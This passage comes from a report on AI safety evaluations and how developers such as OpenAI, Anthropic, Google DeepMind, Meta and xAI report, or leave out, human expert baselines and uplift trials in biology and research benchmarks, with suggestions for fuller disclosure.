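These reports, however, fill few of the gaps in the human comparisons. SecureBio designed the tests and measured the experts itself, so its reports independently check the model's score but not the baseline. Its summary for GPT-6.2 Astra refers to "PhD-level experts" without saying how many there were or how long they had, and readers must go to the technical report or the original papers for more. The baselines also no longer separate the leading models. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol had already outscored every expert on all four of SecureBio's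 knowledge tests.

SecureBio therefore also uses tasks with a different point of comparison. In one, a model has to rebuild a published AI tool for biology from the scientific papers. Without its safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance, depending on the tool. This compares the model with what professional researchers produced, without recruiting anyone. But the model could follow the researchers' description of a tool they had to invent, so a score of 100% does not mean it could have done the original work.

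### The reasons developers give

Some developers explain why a test is missing or limited. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they need internet access. Meta ran sensitive biology tests on an isolated computer cluster without external tools and called the results a lower bound.

Developers appear to have given no reason for other omissions, such as Anthropic's removal of the virology protocol trial and xAI's removal of human scores from its biology results. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in laboratory trials with novices, but readers cannot tell from its later reports whether it ran them, cancelled them or decided not to publish the results.

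Reed and colleagues guess that developers omit other details because a sample question might reveal dangerous information or end up in training data, and because a full account of elicitation could help attackers or competitors. They suggest blacking out the sensitive parts of a question and having third parties attest to details that stay private.

None of these explains why reports omit basic facts about the people, such as how long OpenAI's 12 scientists had for the test or what they were paid. A company might have other reasons for leaving information out. Dyno, for example, may consider how it selects candidates confidential, or the developer may not have recorded the information. In either case, the developer could say so in one sentence.
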